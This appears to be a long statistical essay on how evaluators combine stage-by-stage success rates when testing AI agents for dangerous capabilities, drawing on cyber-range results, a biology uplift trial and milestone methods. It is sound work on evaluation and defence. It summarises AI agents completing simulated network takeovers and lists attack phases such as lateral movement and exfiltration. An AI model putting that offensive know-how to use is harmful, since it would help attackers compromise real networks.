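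Partial credit can give a very different impression depending on the unit used to count it. The best single run passed 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%. AISI estimated that a human expert would need 14 hours for the whole attack and about 6 hours for the steps passed in this run, so the run completed 43% of the attack when measured by expert time. The second figure is lower because the 22 steps passed would have taken an expert about 16 minutes each on average, and the remaining ten about 48 minutes each.

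Steps are easy to count and work well for comparing runs on the same range. Expert hours are a better guide to how much skilled labour an agent replaces, but they are estimates, and AISI has since raised its figure for the whole attack from 14 hours to 20. If the extra six hours all belonged to the last ten steps, the same run would have covered only 30% of the work.

Neither unit measures damage. If the harm is losing control of the whole network, a run that stops at step 31 has caused none of it. If the harm is theft of a file the attacker can reach at step 15, the remaining 17 steps hardly matter. An evaluator concerned with a particular harm should identify the step at which it occurs and report the share of runs that reach that step.

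### Three completions in ten runs

The first completions of "The Last Ones" came in April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the Anthropic model finished all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Opus 4.6, never finished. It averaged 16 steps, with a larger computing budget than in the earlier comparison.

An average of 22 steps describes these ten runs poorly. The three complete runs contributed 96 steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 18. The best run in the earlier study also completed 22 of 32 steps, and no model finished in that study. A reader who sees only the step count can't distinguish a model that sometimes takes over the network from one that never has.

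The completion counts are imprecise because each model had only ten runs. The exact binomial 95% interval for 3 out of 10 runs from about 7% to 65%. If Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 had the same true completion rate and three completions between them, all three would come from the same model about 21% of the time. The six-step gap in the averages is therefore useful additional evidence that Mythos Preview was better. It is weaker evidence than 320 independent steps per model would provide, because a run that gets stuck at one step usually loses all the later ones too.

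AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, adds results for a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier version. The newer version may well be better, but this difference is weak evidence of it. The exact interval for 6 out of 10 is about 26% to 88%, which overlaps most of the interval for 3 out of 10. If two equally capable versions had ten runs each and nine completions between them, their counts would differ by at least this much about 37% of the time.

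Small counts can also change between reports. In early May, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) gave AISI's result for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as 2 completions in 10, and AISI's post later that month gave 3 in 10. One run changed the headline score by ten percentage points, so such a result is better published as "3 of 10" than as "30%".

AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", is an example of one stage blocking the rest. It simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April, but AISI warned that this did not show the model was unable to attack industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the parts of the range that consist of ordinary office computing. The score of zero was a valid end-to-end result, but it gave almost no information about the industrial stage. A month later, the newer version of Mythos Preview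 completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

An evaluator can measure a blocked stage by starting some runs just before it. Ten runs are too few for reporting a conditional rate for each of 32 steps, because the rates for the last steps might be based on only three runs each. Grouping the steps into four or five stages before the test would make the rates more stable.

### When no fixed route exists

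Stage counts become less useful as models improve. A model that completes nearly every run averages close to 32 steps out of 32, so the count can barely rise further. Harder tests may also lack agreed steps. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a range with stronger security and no deliberately planted attack route. AISI reports the result as solved or not solved, which is the right headline result for this kind of test because a score for progress along an expected route would penalize a model that found a better one.

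Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra solved 11 of 11, excluding a run that an infrastructure fault cut short, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved none. Solving 12 of 12 runs is compatible with a true success rate as low as 74% (exact 95% interval), but the gap to the older model is far too large to be due to chance.

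The meaning of the completions is less certain, because a configuration error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. The completions show what the models can do from inside the network, but not whether they could have got in. Mathur reports that AISI plans to test starts outside and inside the network separately. This would divide the result into two stages without assuming a particular route, since any attack from outside must first enter the network.

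### A laboratory trial with nine completions

Stage results are harder to interpret when an evaluation measures how much an AI system helps people. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' safety filters off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five harmless laboratory tasks that together modelled producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Assessors did not know which group a sample came from.

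The main outcome, fixed in advance, was completion of three core tasks. The risk ratio in the table is the success rate with language models divided by the rate without them.

| Outcome | With language models | Internet only | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Cell culture | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
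| Molecular cloning | 12 of 77 (15.6%) | 14 of 76 (18.4%) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 14 of 77 (18.2%) | 9 of 76 (11.8%) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |

The completion rates, 5.2% with model access and 6.6% without, support one firm conclusion, that access to these models did not raise the novices' rate by anything like 20 percentage points. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that the rate would rise from 18.8% to 40.4%, a difference of 21.6 points, but the interval for the actual difference runs from −9.9 to +6.9 points.

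The lack of a significant effect does not support the conclusion that the models made no difference. The interval for the risk ratio includes 2.15, the relative increase assumed in the plan, so the models could have more than doubled the success rate. With only nine completions in the whole trial, the chance of detecting a doubling of the odds was about 36%.

The main outcome, 5.2%, is the share of participants who passed three linked tests, which is not quite an end-to-end rate. Participants could work on several tasks in parallel, and the team supplied key materials for virus production, so nobody had to carry their own product from one task to the next. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that participants did not integrate the steps into one workflow. A real attempt would also involve obtaining the materials and setting up a laboratory, which the trial left out.

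### Uplift per task and progress per step

Because completions were so rare, Hong and colleagues partially pooled data from all five tasks in a hierarchical model, which they fitted after seeing the results. They estimated that language models would multiply the success rate on a typical new task of this kind by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability of any benefit.

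The estimate of 1.42 is a reasonable best guess about the average task, and a reader could use it to plan a larger trial. The interval includes a reduction in success, and the analysis was not the one planned in advance, so the estimate does not confirm a benefit. It also does not apply to the whole sequence. The model's estimate for completing all three tasks is 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35), whereas cubing 1.42 would give 2.9. Predicting the effect on a new task depends on how much the effect varies between tasks, which is hard to estimate from only five.

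Hong and colleagues write that the upper limit of 2.62 likely rules out larger effects on a typical task. This finding applies to novices with four hours of training and to mid-2025 models. They caution that their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate, which someone checking a risk threshold would need.

The results by step look more favourable to the language models. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into smaller procedural steps, and the group with language models had the higher completion rate at 21 of 22 steps. However, these rates are cumulative. If language models only helped more people to start a task, that group would tend to stay ahead at every later step without any further help. The 21 leads are therefore closer to four pieces of evidence, one per task, and these four are not fully independent because they come from the same participants. The team's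 statistical model of progress treats each person's furthest step as a single observation. It gives a probability of benefit between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

In molecular cloning, more people reached an intermediate milestone with language models than with the internet alone, but a smaller share of them went on to full success. The milestone required one nearly correct product, and full success required two perfect ones. With language models, 22 people reached the milestone and 12 of those succeeded (55%). With the internet alone, 18 reached it and 14 of those succeeded (78%). These conditional rates do not establish that language models help at the start and get in the way at the end.

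The numbers are small enough that chance could explain the difference. Even with larger numbers, the comparison could mislead, because random assignment made the two groups comparable at the start of the trial but not at the milestone. If language models helped some weaker participants reach the milestone, the people remaining in that group would be less skilled on average, and their conditional rate would be lower even if the models never harmed anyone's work. In a randomized trial, the cumulative rates are the fair comparison between groups, and the conditional rates mainly show where people drop out.

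A milestone is a stage only if everyone must pass it to succeed. In virus production, 10 people with language models reached the milestone and 14 met the criterion for success, so dividing 14 by 10 would give a conditional success rate of 140%. The two criteria measured different things, and some people met the later one without meeting the earlier one.

Reporting results by stage also creates more chances of finding an effect by luck. Language models showed the clearest advantage in cell culture, with a one-sided p-value of 0.059 among all participants and 0.025 among the 128 who attended nearly every session. The team tested four tasks separately and did not adjust for multiple tests. If the tests were independent and the models helped with none of the tasks, at least one test would be significant about 19% of the time. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the public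 summary by Active Site, the organisation behind the trial, gives the result for the full set of core tasks first and the positive trend second. That order gives most prominence to the outcome chosen before anyone knew the results.

### Different evidence for different stages

Reports should separate computer-based work from laboratory work because the evidence about them conflicts. The laboratory trial found nothing comparable to the results on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that language models let novices outperform people with only the internet, and even experts, on computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

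Averaging these findings into a "moderate" uplift would misdescribe both kinds of work. The benchmarks measure knowledge precisely, while the trial gives an imprecise estimate of something much closer to the actual risk. If hands-on work stops most novices, better answers on a screen will do little to raise the end-to-end success rate, and the laboratory evidence should count for more. However, GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* cautions that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real-world effects.

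Laboratory success is only one part of the path to harm. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters what a much larger effect in a repeat of the trial would imply, and they associated a fivefold uplift with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Because that association is a judgement rather than a measurement, a report that uses it should give the laboratory result and the forecast as separate figures.

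## Can stage results be multiplied into an overall success rate?

Stage results can be multiplied if every factor is a true conditional success rate for the same agent on the same kind of run. Written as a probability, the conditional success rate of stage 2 is P(2 | 1) = P(1 and 2) / P(1). Multiplying both sides by P(1) gives

P(1 and 2) = P(1) × P(2 | 1)

Repeating the step for each further stage gives the chain rule:

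P(all n stages) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1 and 2) × … × P(n | all earlier stages)

The chain rule doesn't require the stages to be independent. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 runs pass the first stage, 100 of those pass the second and 60 of those pass the third. The conditional rates are 40%, 25% and 60%, and their product is 6%. This has to equal the end-to-end rate of 60 in 1,000, because the intermediate counts cancel:

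400/1,000 × 100/400 × 60/100 = 60/1,000

When all the rates come from one set of complete runs, multiplying them is safe but unnecessary, since the evaluator could have just counted the 60. Multiplication is more useful, but also riskier, when the rates come from elsewhere, such as separate tests of each stage or expert judgement.

Using even one rate from elsewhere can change the result. Multiplying the crash rates that Shi and colleagues measured (about 25% for Opus 4.5 and 30% for GPT-5.2-Codex) by the patch-only rates gives about 20.5% and 17.5%, which puts Opus 4.5 ahead. The actual end-to-end rates were 19.2% and 20.7%, which puts GPT-5.2-Codex ahead, though chance could explain a gap that small.

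### The milestone method

Evaluators test stages separately mainly because complete successes can be very rare. If an agent finishes a task once in 1,000 runs, an evaluator needs 1,000 complete runs on average to see it happen. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a cheaper approach in 2024, the milestone method. It has four steps:

1. The evaluator divides the task into milestones that the agent must reach in a fixed order.
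2. For each milestone, the evaluator prepares a state in which all the earlier milestones are already complete. A person can write this state by hand, or the evaluator can copy it from a run in which the agent got that far by itself.
3. The agent starts from the prepared state many times, and the evaluator records how often it reaches the next milestone.
4. The evaluator multiplies the success rates.

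Measuring each stage separately makes better use of the runs. Suppose a task has two stages with conditional success rates of 10% each, so the end-to-end rate is 1%. A set of 100 complete runs has a 37% chance of containing no successes, and the standard error is 1.0 percentage point, as large as the rate itself. With 100 starts at each stage, the standard error of the product is 0.43 points. Using the same 200 starts for complete runs would give a standard error of 0.70 points, because nine out of ten complete runs end at the first stage and provide no information about the second.

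A precise estimate can still be wrong. In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) compared the milestone method's estimates with actual end-to-end success rates on ten tasks. Most came from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, and involved running Python code, using a command line, and solving logic and maths problems. They chose tasks where each step depends on the result of the one before, which should suit the method. The agents ran on GPT-4o, or on the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo for some easier tasks. The team ran the agent 100 times on each full task and 100 times on each milestone, starting the milestone runs from states the agent had reached in earlier successful attempts.

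The agent had to submit its intermediate answers as well as its final one, so the team could count successes in two ways. The estimates were good when a complete run counted as a success only if every milestone was correct and in the right order. The true rate fell outside the 97.5% interval for one of the ten tasks, but even a perfect method would miss at least once in ten such intervals about 22% of the time. The "true" rates were also estimates, based on 100 runs.

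When only the final answer counted, the true rate fell outside the interval for seven of the ten tasks, and the milestone method consistently underestimated it. Only the rule for success changed between the two comparisons, so small samples and badly prepared states can't explain the difference.

### Routes that the milestones leave out

Højmark and colleagues attribute the low estimates to successful runs that don't follow the prescribed milestones. An agent's end-to-end success rate has two parts:

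P(success) = P(success through every milestone in order) + P(success by any other route)

The product of the stage rates estimates only how often an agent succeeds by passing every milestone. Some tasks can be done in a different order. For example, a person can solve the clues of a crossword in almost any order, and a programmer with a large faulty program can often choose which bug to fix first. An agent that finishes a task in an unexpected order fails the milestones, so the product leaves out its success. If the stage rates are accurate, the product can therefore be lower than the overall success rate but never higher.

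In a safety test, underestimating an agent's success rate is worse than overestimating it. Suppose an agent completes an attack along the planned route in 5% of runs and another way in a further 10%. The milestone method gives a success rate of 5%, which is below a risk threshold of 10%, but the agent succeeds in 15% of runs. Højmark and colleagues expect the problem to grow as tasks become more complex, because evaluators will foresee a smaller share of the possible solutions. It is worst on tests like AISI's newest cyber range, which has no planted route.

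An evaluator who knows of an alternative route can include it. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, a proposal for risk thresholds that all AI companies would share, do this for the first stage of a cyberattack. An attacker can get in by phishing, which means tricking someone into giving access, or by exploiting a software vulnerability. If the two routes succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is

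1 − (1 − phishing rate)(1 − vulnerability rate)

If two routes through a stage have success rates of 30% and 40%, the formula gives a 58% chance that at least one works. An evaluator who listed only phishing would multiply by 30% instead of 58%, which would roughly halve the estimate for the whole attack. Anterola and colleagues make the same correction for biological attacks, treating acquisition and delivery as stages with several possible routes. The formula leaves out routes that nobody has thought of, so a product of stage rates remains a lower bound in most realistic tasks.

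### One cause behind several stages

Stage rates can be the wrong numbers to multiply if one cause affects several stages. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example, in which the agent succeeds at every stage in campaigns where a hidden factor is present and fails at every stage in the others. The factor might be an old version of some software on the target network.

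Suppose the factor is present 10% of the time and the attack has two stages. Testing each stage separately on fresh networks will give a success rate of 10% for both, and multiplying these gives 1%. But the agent completes the attack 10% of the time, because any run that passes the first stage must be on a vulnerable network and is therefore certain to pass the second. The chain rule still holds, since 10% × 100% is 10%, but it requires the second stage's success rate among runs that passed the first, not its rate on fresh networks.

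Milder versions of this are probably common. Suppose an agent passes each of two stages 50% of the time on badly defended networks and 10% of the time on well-defended ones, and that half of the networks are of each kind. Its average rate is 30% at both stages, which gives a product of 9%. The actual end-to-end rate is 25% on the badly defended networks and 1% on the others, or 13% on average. In general,

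average end-to-end rate = average first-stage rate × average second-stage rate + covariance of the two rates across networks

The covariance here is 0.04, which accounts for the missing four points. It is positive whenever targets that are easy at one stage tend to be easy at the next. It can also be negative, for example if organisations with weak outer defences keep their valuable data offline, and then the product is too high. An evaluator can avoid the error by multiplying the rates for each network first and then averaging the results.

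The choice of prepared state matters for the same reason. A copy of a network that the agent has already entered preserves whatever made that network easy to enter. If a person instead sets up a new network and places the agent inside, the test loses this information, and the second-stage rate will measure success on a typical network rather than one the agent could have reached.

### Repeated attempts and saved progress

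The chain rule gives the success rate for one complete run, but someone who wants to misuse a model can keep trying. How much the extra attempts help depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. In a four-stage task, an agent that has to start over after every failure needs four successes in a row, while one that keeps its progress needs only four in total.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculated this difference for a test with a "clean sheet", meaning no successes. They used a published result from Phuong and colleagues, who had divided the task "Implement paper" into four milestones. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten starts at every milestone. The question is how many attempts at individual milestones such an agent could make in total before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence.

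If every milestone has the same true success rate p, then after 40 failures the formula for zero successes, with 2.5% in place of 5%, gives an upper limit of 8.8% for p. At that rate, the chance of passing four milestones in a row is 0.088⁴, or about 0.006%. If the rates differ, the product can't be higher than this.

Now suppose that every failure erases all progress. In B attempts, a run of four successes can end at any of B − 3 points, so the chance of completing the task is at most

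(B − 3) × 0.006%

This stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. The formula slightly overstates the risk because an agent that fails partway through has used up some of the points at which a new run of successes could have started. A computer-assisted proof raises the limit to 185 attempts, and the chance can exceed 1% at 186.

If the agent keeps its progress, the four successes can come on any of its attempts. At a success rate of 8.8%, the chance of at least four successes is about 0.8% in 10 attempts and 1.2% in 11, so the same test results certify only 10 attempts. With 169 attempts and saved progress, an agent with an 8.8% success rate would be more than 99.9% likely to finish.

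The table gives results from Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues for other test sizes, at the same 1% risk and 97.5% confidence. The figures for lost progress come from the simple formula, without the computer-assisted extension.

| Milestones | Failures at each milestone | Attempts certified if failure erases progress | Attempts certified if progress is kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 15 | 6 |
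| 4 | 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 4 | 40 | 37,061 | 37 |
| 6 | 10 | 222,455 | 31 |

Doubling the number of starts from 10 to 20 at each of four milestones multiplies the certified attempts by 14 if failure erases all progress, but only by about 2 if it doesn't. An evaluator who assumes that failure erases all progress can therefore certify many more attempts with a modest amount of extra testing, so the assumption needs a good justification.

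A failed attempt often doesn't erase an attacker's earlier progress. An intruder may have to start again if defenders detect and expel them, but one who still has a stolen password can continue from there. Similarly, someone using a model to write a program can save each working part. Unless the evaluator can say what would erase an attacker's progress, 10 attempts is the safer conclusion from this record.

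Many tasks lie between the two extremes because they have checkpoints, after which a failure no longer erases all progress. A stretch without a checkpoint takes very roughly 1/pᵐ attempts to pass, where p is the success rate at each milestone and m is the number of milestones. When p is 8.8%, that is about 11 attempts for one milestone, 130 for two and 17,000 for four. An attacker with a few thousand attempts will almost certainly get through the short stretches, so only the long ones provide any protection. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove that when the risk is small, the most efficient test divides nearly all its starts equally among the milestones in stretches that the attacker is still unlikely to complete.

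All these certificates depend on assumptions that the tests don't check. The agent must be unable to skip a milestone or reach the goal by another route, but this happened in the experiment by Højmark and colleagues. Its chance of passing a milestone must also never exceed its chance in the tests, whatever has happened earlier in the campaign. This second assumption fails if the agent learns from its mistakes, if the prepared states are harder than those it reaches by itself, or if one cause affects success at several stages.

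The possibility of a common cause removes most of the benefit of testing by stage. Under the paper's assumptions, the 40 failures limit the chance of success in a single complete run to about 0.006%. If the stages can depend on each other in any way, 40 failures at separate stages provide no more assurance than 40 failed complete runs. A conservative formula from software reliability research, which Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite, then gives a limit of about 9%, roughly 1,500 times higher for the same test results. The paper therefore presents its figures as conditional on its assumptions and makes no claim about how safe the Gemini models were.

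### A product of 0.084 and a measured rate of 0.60

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* gives two success rates, about sevenfold apart, for what looks like the same attack, the takeover of a company's network. One is the product of success rates for eight phases. The other comes from AISI's range "The Last Ones", which the newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed in 6 of 10 attempts. Anterola and colleagues describe both as estimates of how often an attacker completes the full chain, and they leave the gap as an open question.

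| Phase | Success rate, given all earlier phases | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Initial access | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Execution (running malicious code) | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Privilege escalation (gaining wider permissions) | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| Lateral movement (spreading to other machines) | 0.65 | 0.137 |
| Collection (gathering data) | 0.90 | 0.123 |
| Exfiltration (copying the data out) | 0.85 | 0.104 |
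| Impact (damage or extortion) | 0.80 | 0.084 |

Part of the gap exists because the two figures cover different parts of the attack. The agent starts the range with initial access, whereas the product includes a 40% chance of failing to get in. Leaving that phase out raises the product from 0.084 to 0.139. The range ends when the agent has full control of the network, so it may also omit some or all of the impact phase. Leaving out the whole impact phase as well raises the product to 0.174.

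Together, these two phases account for a factor of about 2.1 in the 7.2-fold gap, leaving a factor of 3.4 between 0.174 and 0.60. Chance is unlikely to explain the rest. The exact 95% interval for 6 completions in 10 runs has a lower bound of 26%, and an agent with a true rate of 17.4% would complete at least six of ten runs only about 0.3% of the time. The earlier version of Mythos Preview completed 3 of 10 runs, which is compatible with all three products.

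The phase rates are a more likely source of the remaining gap, because Anterola and colleagues took them from a model of a different attack, ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses. On the range, the hardest phases are lateral movement and exfiltration. When the team varied the rates for those two phases over a plausible span, the full product fell between about 0.05 and 0.12. Removing initial access and impact from the highest product gives 0.24, which is still slightly below the interval for the range result.

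The attacker may be different too. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), the source of the ransomware model, first models human attackers with little or no help from AI and then estimates how AI would change the attackers' results. Neither case is an AI agent working alone. If the borrowed rates describe attackers without AI, there is no reason to expect their product to match Mythos Preview's result. Real businesses also have people and software trying to stop an intruder, while nobody defends the range.

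Dependence between phases could also contribute, because attackers who have passed the earlier phases are more skilled than average or have found a weaker target. Anterola and colleagues define each rate as conditional on the earlier phases but acknowledge that their cyber model omits correlation between stages. If the rates are closer to averages over all attackers, multiplying them gives an overall success rate that is too low.

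The disagreement about any single phase is smaller than the totals suggest. Five phases remain after removing reconnaissance, initial access and impact, and the geometric mean of the table's rates for them is about 70%. A mean of 90% would give a product of about 0.6. An expert could easily choose 70% for a phase where 90% was right, and making that error in all five phases would produce the whole remaining gap.

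Neither figure is a good estimate of the success rate for a real attack from outside. The paper's estimate of expected harm uses 0.60 for two kinds of attack on large companies, which treats every attacker as already inside an undefended network. Multiplying 0.60 by the table's rate for initial access would give 0.36, which still doesn't account for defenders. The 6 completions in 10 are sound evidence of what the agent can do after getting in, and a report should present them as that.

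### The multiple-stage fallacy

If someone divides an event into ten stages and judges each one 80% likely, the product is 11%. If they divide the same event into four stages at 80% each, it is 41%. The results differ only because the number of stages differs, since 80% sounds reasonable in both cases. For ten stages to give 41%, each would have to be about 91% likely on average.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named this the multiple-stage fallacy. The blog post *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016) quotes his argument and replies to it. Yudkowsky identifies three mistakes. People don't adjust their beliefs enough when they imagine that all the earlier stages have succeeded. They overlook alternative routes that make some of the listed stages unnecessary. They also prefer moderate probabilities to ones near 0% or 100%, so a long enough list can make anything look unlikely. He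 adds that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more stages.

Yudkowsky's main example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who divided Donald Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination into six stages. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver judged the later stages using his beliefs at the time, without accounting for what winning the earlier stages would show about Trump. If Trump had won the first four stages, he would have been a much stronger candidate than Silver believed, and much more likely to win the last two. This is the same hidden-cause problem, except that the hidden cause is the candidate's strength and the rates are imagined by a person rather than measured.

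Yudkowsky's other example was jefftk's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. In his reply, jefftk points out that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps, and had looked for alternative routes but found none likely enough to matter. He denies being a motivated sceptic, saying that he wanted cryonics to work and had decided in advance what probability would persuade him to sign up.

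He accepts two of the criticisms in part. He thinks such predictions should be taken less seriously because it is hard to imagine several surprising successes and then reason as if they had happened. An early version of his estimate also had so many categories for "other" failures that together they gave a 75% chance of failing. But he still thinks listing the steps is better than guessing the total, because it makes people consider what has to go right. Businesses regularly estimate what share of visitors will become customers by multiplying the rates for each step, and he says this works fairly well.

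Two failed or disputed forecasts don't show that the method usually fails, and jefftk gives no figures for the business estimates. The business case is also easier, because a company can observe how many visitors pass each step and compare the multiplied estimate with actual sales. Experts who judge the stages of an unprecedented attack have no actual results to compare their estimates with.

Measured rates are safer to multiply than judged ones. When an evaluator observes complete runs, adding another stage can't change the product, because the new count cancels out. If the evaluator tests the stages separately, the counts don't cancel, and adding a stage can change the product. For instance, the milestone method's original version treats every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely before the test. After s successes in n starts, its average estimate for a milestone is (s + 1)/(n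 + 2). An agent that passes all ten starts gets 11/12, or 92%, which is sensible for one milestone. With ten such milestones, multiplying the estimates gives an overall rate of 42%, even though the agent passed all 100 starts.

The number of milestones has an even larger effect on the certificates for clean sheets. Suppose an evaluator has 40 failures to report and every failure erases all progress. If the task has two milestones with 20 failures each, the formula from Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues gives a certificate for 2 attempts at 1% risk. Four milestones with 10 failures each give 169 attempts, and eight milestones with 5 failures each give about 2.8 million. This last figure is correct if all eight milestones are necessary and no common cause connects them. An evaluator who added four invented milestones to a four-milestone task would also get 2.8 million, but with less reason to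 believe it.

Phuong and colleagues also proposed a method for estimating the success rate of agents that can't pass a milestone unaided, and its formula contains the fallacy. At each step, the agent produces several possible actions, which the evaluator ranks by how likely the model was to produce them. A human expert then picks the highest-ranked action that would make progress. If that action is at position i, the method multiplies the estimated success rate by 1/(i(i + 1)). This factor is 1/2 for the first action, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third.

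Even a perfect step therefore halves the estimate. An agent whose first suggestion is always good gets an estimated success rate of 1 in 1,024 on a ten-step task, although it might complete the task almost every time without help. When Højmark and colleagues tested this method on their agentic tasks, its estimates were consistently too low and had little relation to the actual success rates.

Long lists can exaggerate a risk as well. Someone who lists ten independent routes to a disaster and gives each a 10% chance will get a total of 65%. Moderate guesses push the total down when every item is necessary and up when any one is enough.

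For AI agents, the experiment by Højmark and colleagues is better evidence than either side offered in the original dispute, because its low estimates can't be explained by people guessing moderate probabilities for each stage or by a sceptic adding extra stages. Evaluators can repeat this check for their own milestones by using an easier version of the task or a stronger model, so that some runs succeed from start to finish.

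When the rates come from experts, such a comparison may not be possible, but the evaluator can still test whether the overall rate depends on the number of stages. One way is to merge two neighbouring stages and ask different experts for the chance of passing both. If the first group gave 80% for each stage, the second group should give about 64%. If the second group also says 80%, the original product was too sensitive to how the task was divided.

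## How does parameter uncertainty change what a combined figure says?

Even where multiplying stage rates is the right way to reach a total, each rate is uncertain, and the total inherits all of that uncertainty. Suppose an evaluator tests an agent on four stages of an attack, with ten runs at each stage. Every run starts from a state in which the earlier stages are complete. The agent succeeds in 8, 6, 5 and 2 of the runs, so the estimated end-to-end rate is

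0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.048

or 4.8%. If a risk threshold stood at 10%, the agent would seem to be safely below it. But the approximate 95% interval for the product runs from 1.1% to 22%.

### Adding up uncertainty with logarithms

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. If the errors in the factors are independent, the variance of that sum is the sum of their variances. For a stage with s successes in n runs,

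variance of the log rate ≈ 1/s − 1/n

| Stage | Successes in 10 runs | Variance of the log rate | Share of the total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 0.025 | 4% |
| Second | 6 | 0.067 | 11% |
| Third | 5 | 0.100 | 17% |
| Fourth | 2 | 0.400 | 68% |
| Product | | 0.592 | 100% |

The standard error of the log product is √0.592, or 0.77, and 1.96 times this is 1.51. Adding or subtracting 1.51 on the logarithmic scale is the same as multiplying or dividing by e^1.51, or about 4.5, on the ordinary scale. The limits are therefore 4.8% divided by e^1.51 and 4.8% multiplied by e^1.51.

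The last stage contributes about two thirds of the variance, so extra runs help most there. If the evaluator adds 40 runs at the last stage and the success rate stays at 20%, the interval narrows to about 1.7%–13%. Adding the 40 runs at the first stage instead would leave it at 1.1%–21%. With 40 more runs, the last stage's variance falls to 0.08, less than the third stage's, so further runs would help more at another stage. Adding ten runs at every stage would have done nearly as well as adding 40 at the last, with an interval of 1.7%–14%.

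These intervals are all approximations, and the formula fails for a stage with no successes because it divides by zero. Monte Carlo simulation avoids this. The evaluator describes the plausible values of each stage's rate with a probability distribution, draws one value at random from each distribution, multiplies the four values, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the products shows the uncertainty in the combined figure.

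A common starting assumption is that every rate from 0% to 100% is equally plausible before the test. The rates then follow beta distributions, and the simulated products have a median of about 4.7% and a 95% interval from just under 1% to about 14%. The upper limit is well below the logarithmic method's 22%, mainly because the last stage's upper limit is 69% under that method and only 52% under the beta distribution. Neither limit for that stage is very reliable, because it had only two successes in ten runs. In the simulation, the agent's overall success rate has about an 11% chance of being above the 10% threshold, which is more useful to a decision-maker than the 4.8% estimate alone.

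### When the errors share a cause

Independent errors partly cancel out, because some rates will be too high and others too low, but errors with a common cause don't cancel. For example, a lenient grading program would raise all four rates, and poor elicitation would lower them all.

If the errors were perfectly correlated, the standard errors of the log rates would add up, instead of their variances, to 1.37. The interval would then widen to about 0.3% to 70%. The approximation is especially rough here because the upper limit implies a success rate of 109% at the first stage. Capping that rate at 100% lowers the upper limit to 64%. Correlated errors are a separate problem from dependence between stages, which can make the product wrong as an estimate. They can leave the estimate unchanged and still make an interval that assumes independent errors far too narrow.

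Sokolov, Giudici and Kolesnikov (2026), in *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores*, derive a formula for cases between these extremes. Let R be the width of the correct interval divided by the width of the interval that assumes independence. Then

R² = 1 + (m − 1) × r

where r is a weighted average of the correlations between the components' errors, and m is the effective number of components. If all components contribute equally to the uncertainty, m is simply their number, and if one component supplies all of it, m is 1. The four-stage example has an m of about 3.1. Applying the formula to its log rates with an average correlation of 0.3 makes the interval 28% wider on the logarithmic scale, or about 0.7% to 33%.

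The formula also shows that assuming independence makes an interval too wide when the average correlation is negative. If the composite score is its lowest component, errors in the other components don't affect it unless two components are nearly tied for lowest.

Sokolov and colleagues measured how parameter uncertainty affects scores that combine accuracy, explainability and robustness. All three measures came from the same test data, so an unusual sample could shift them together. The team estimated how their errors varied together by recalculating all the measures on each of 2,000 bootstrap samples.

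On a standard dataset of German loan applicants, with 300 test cases, the effect on a single model's score was small. Across two models and four ways of combining the measures, assuming independence changed the interval's width by between −3.1% (too wide) and +1.3% (too narrow). It mattered much more when the team multiplied the two models' scores:

| | Credit models | Simulated agent checks |
|---|---|---|
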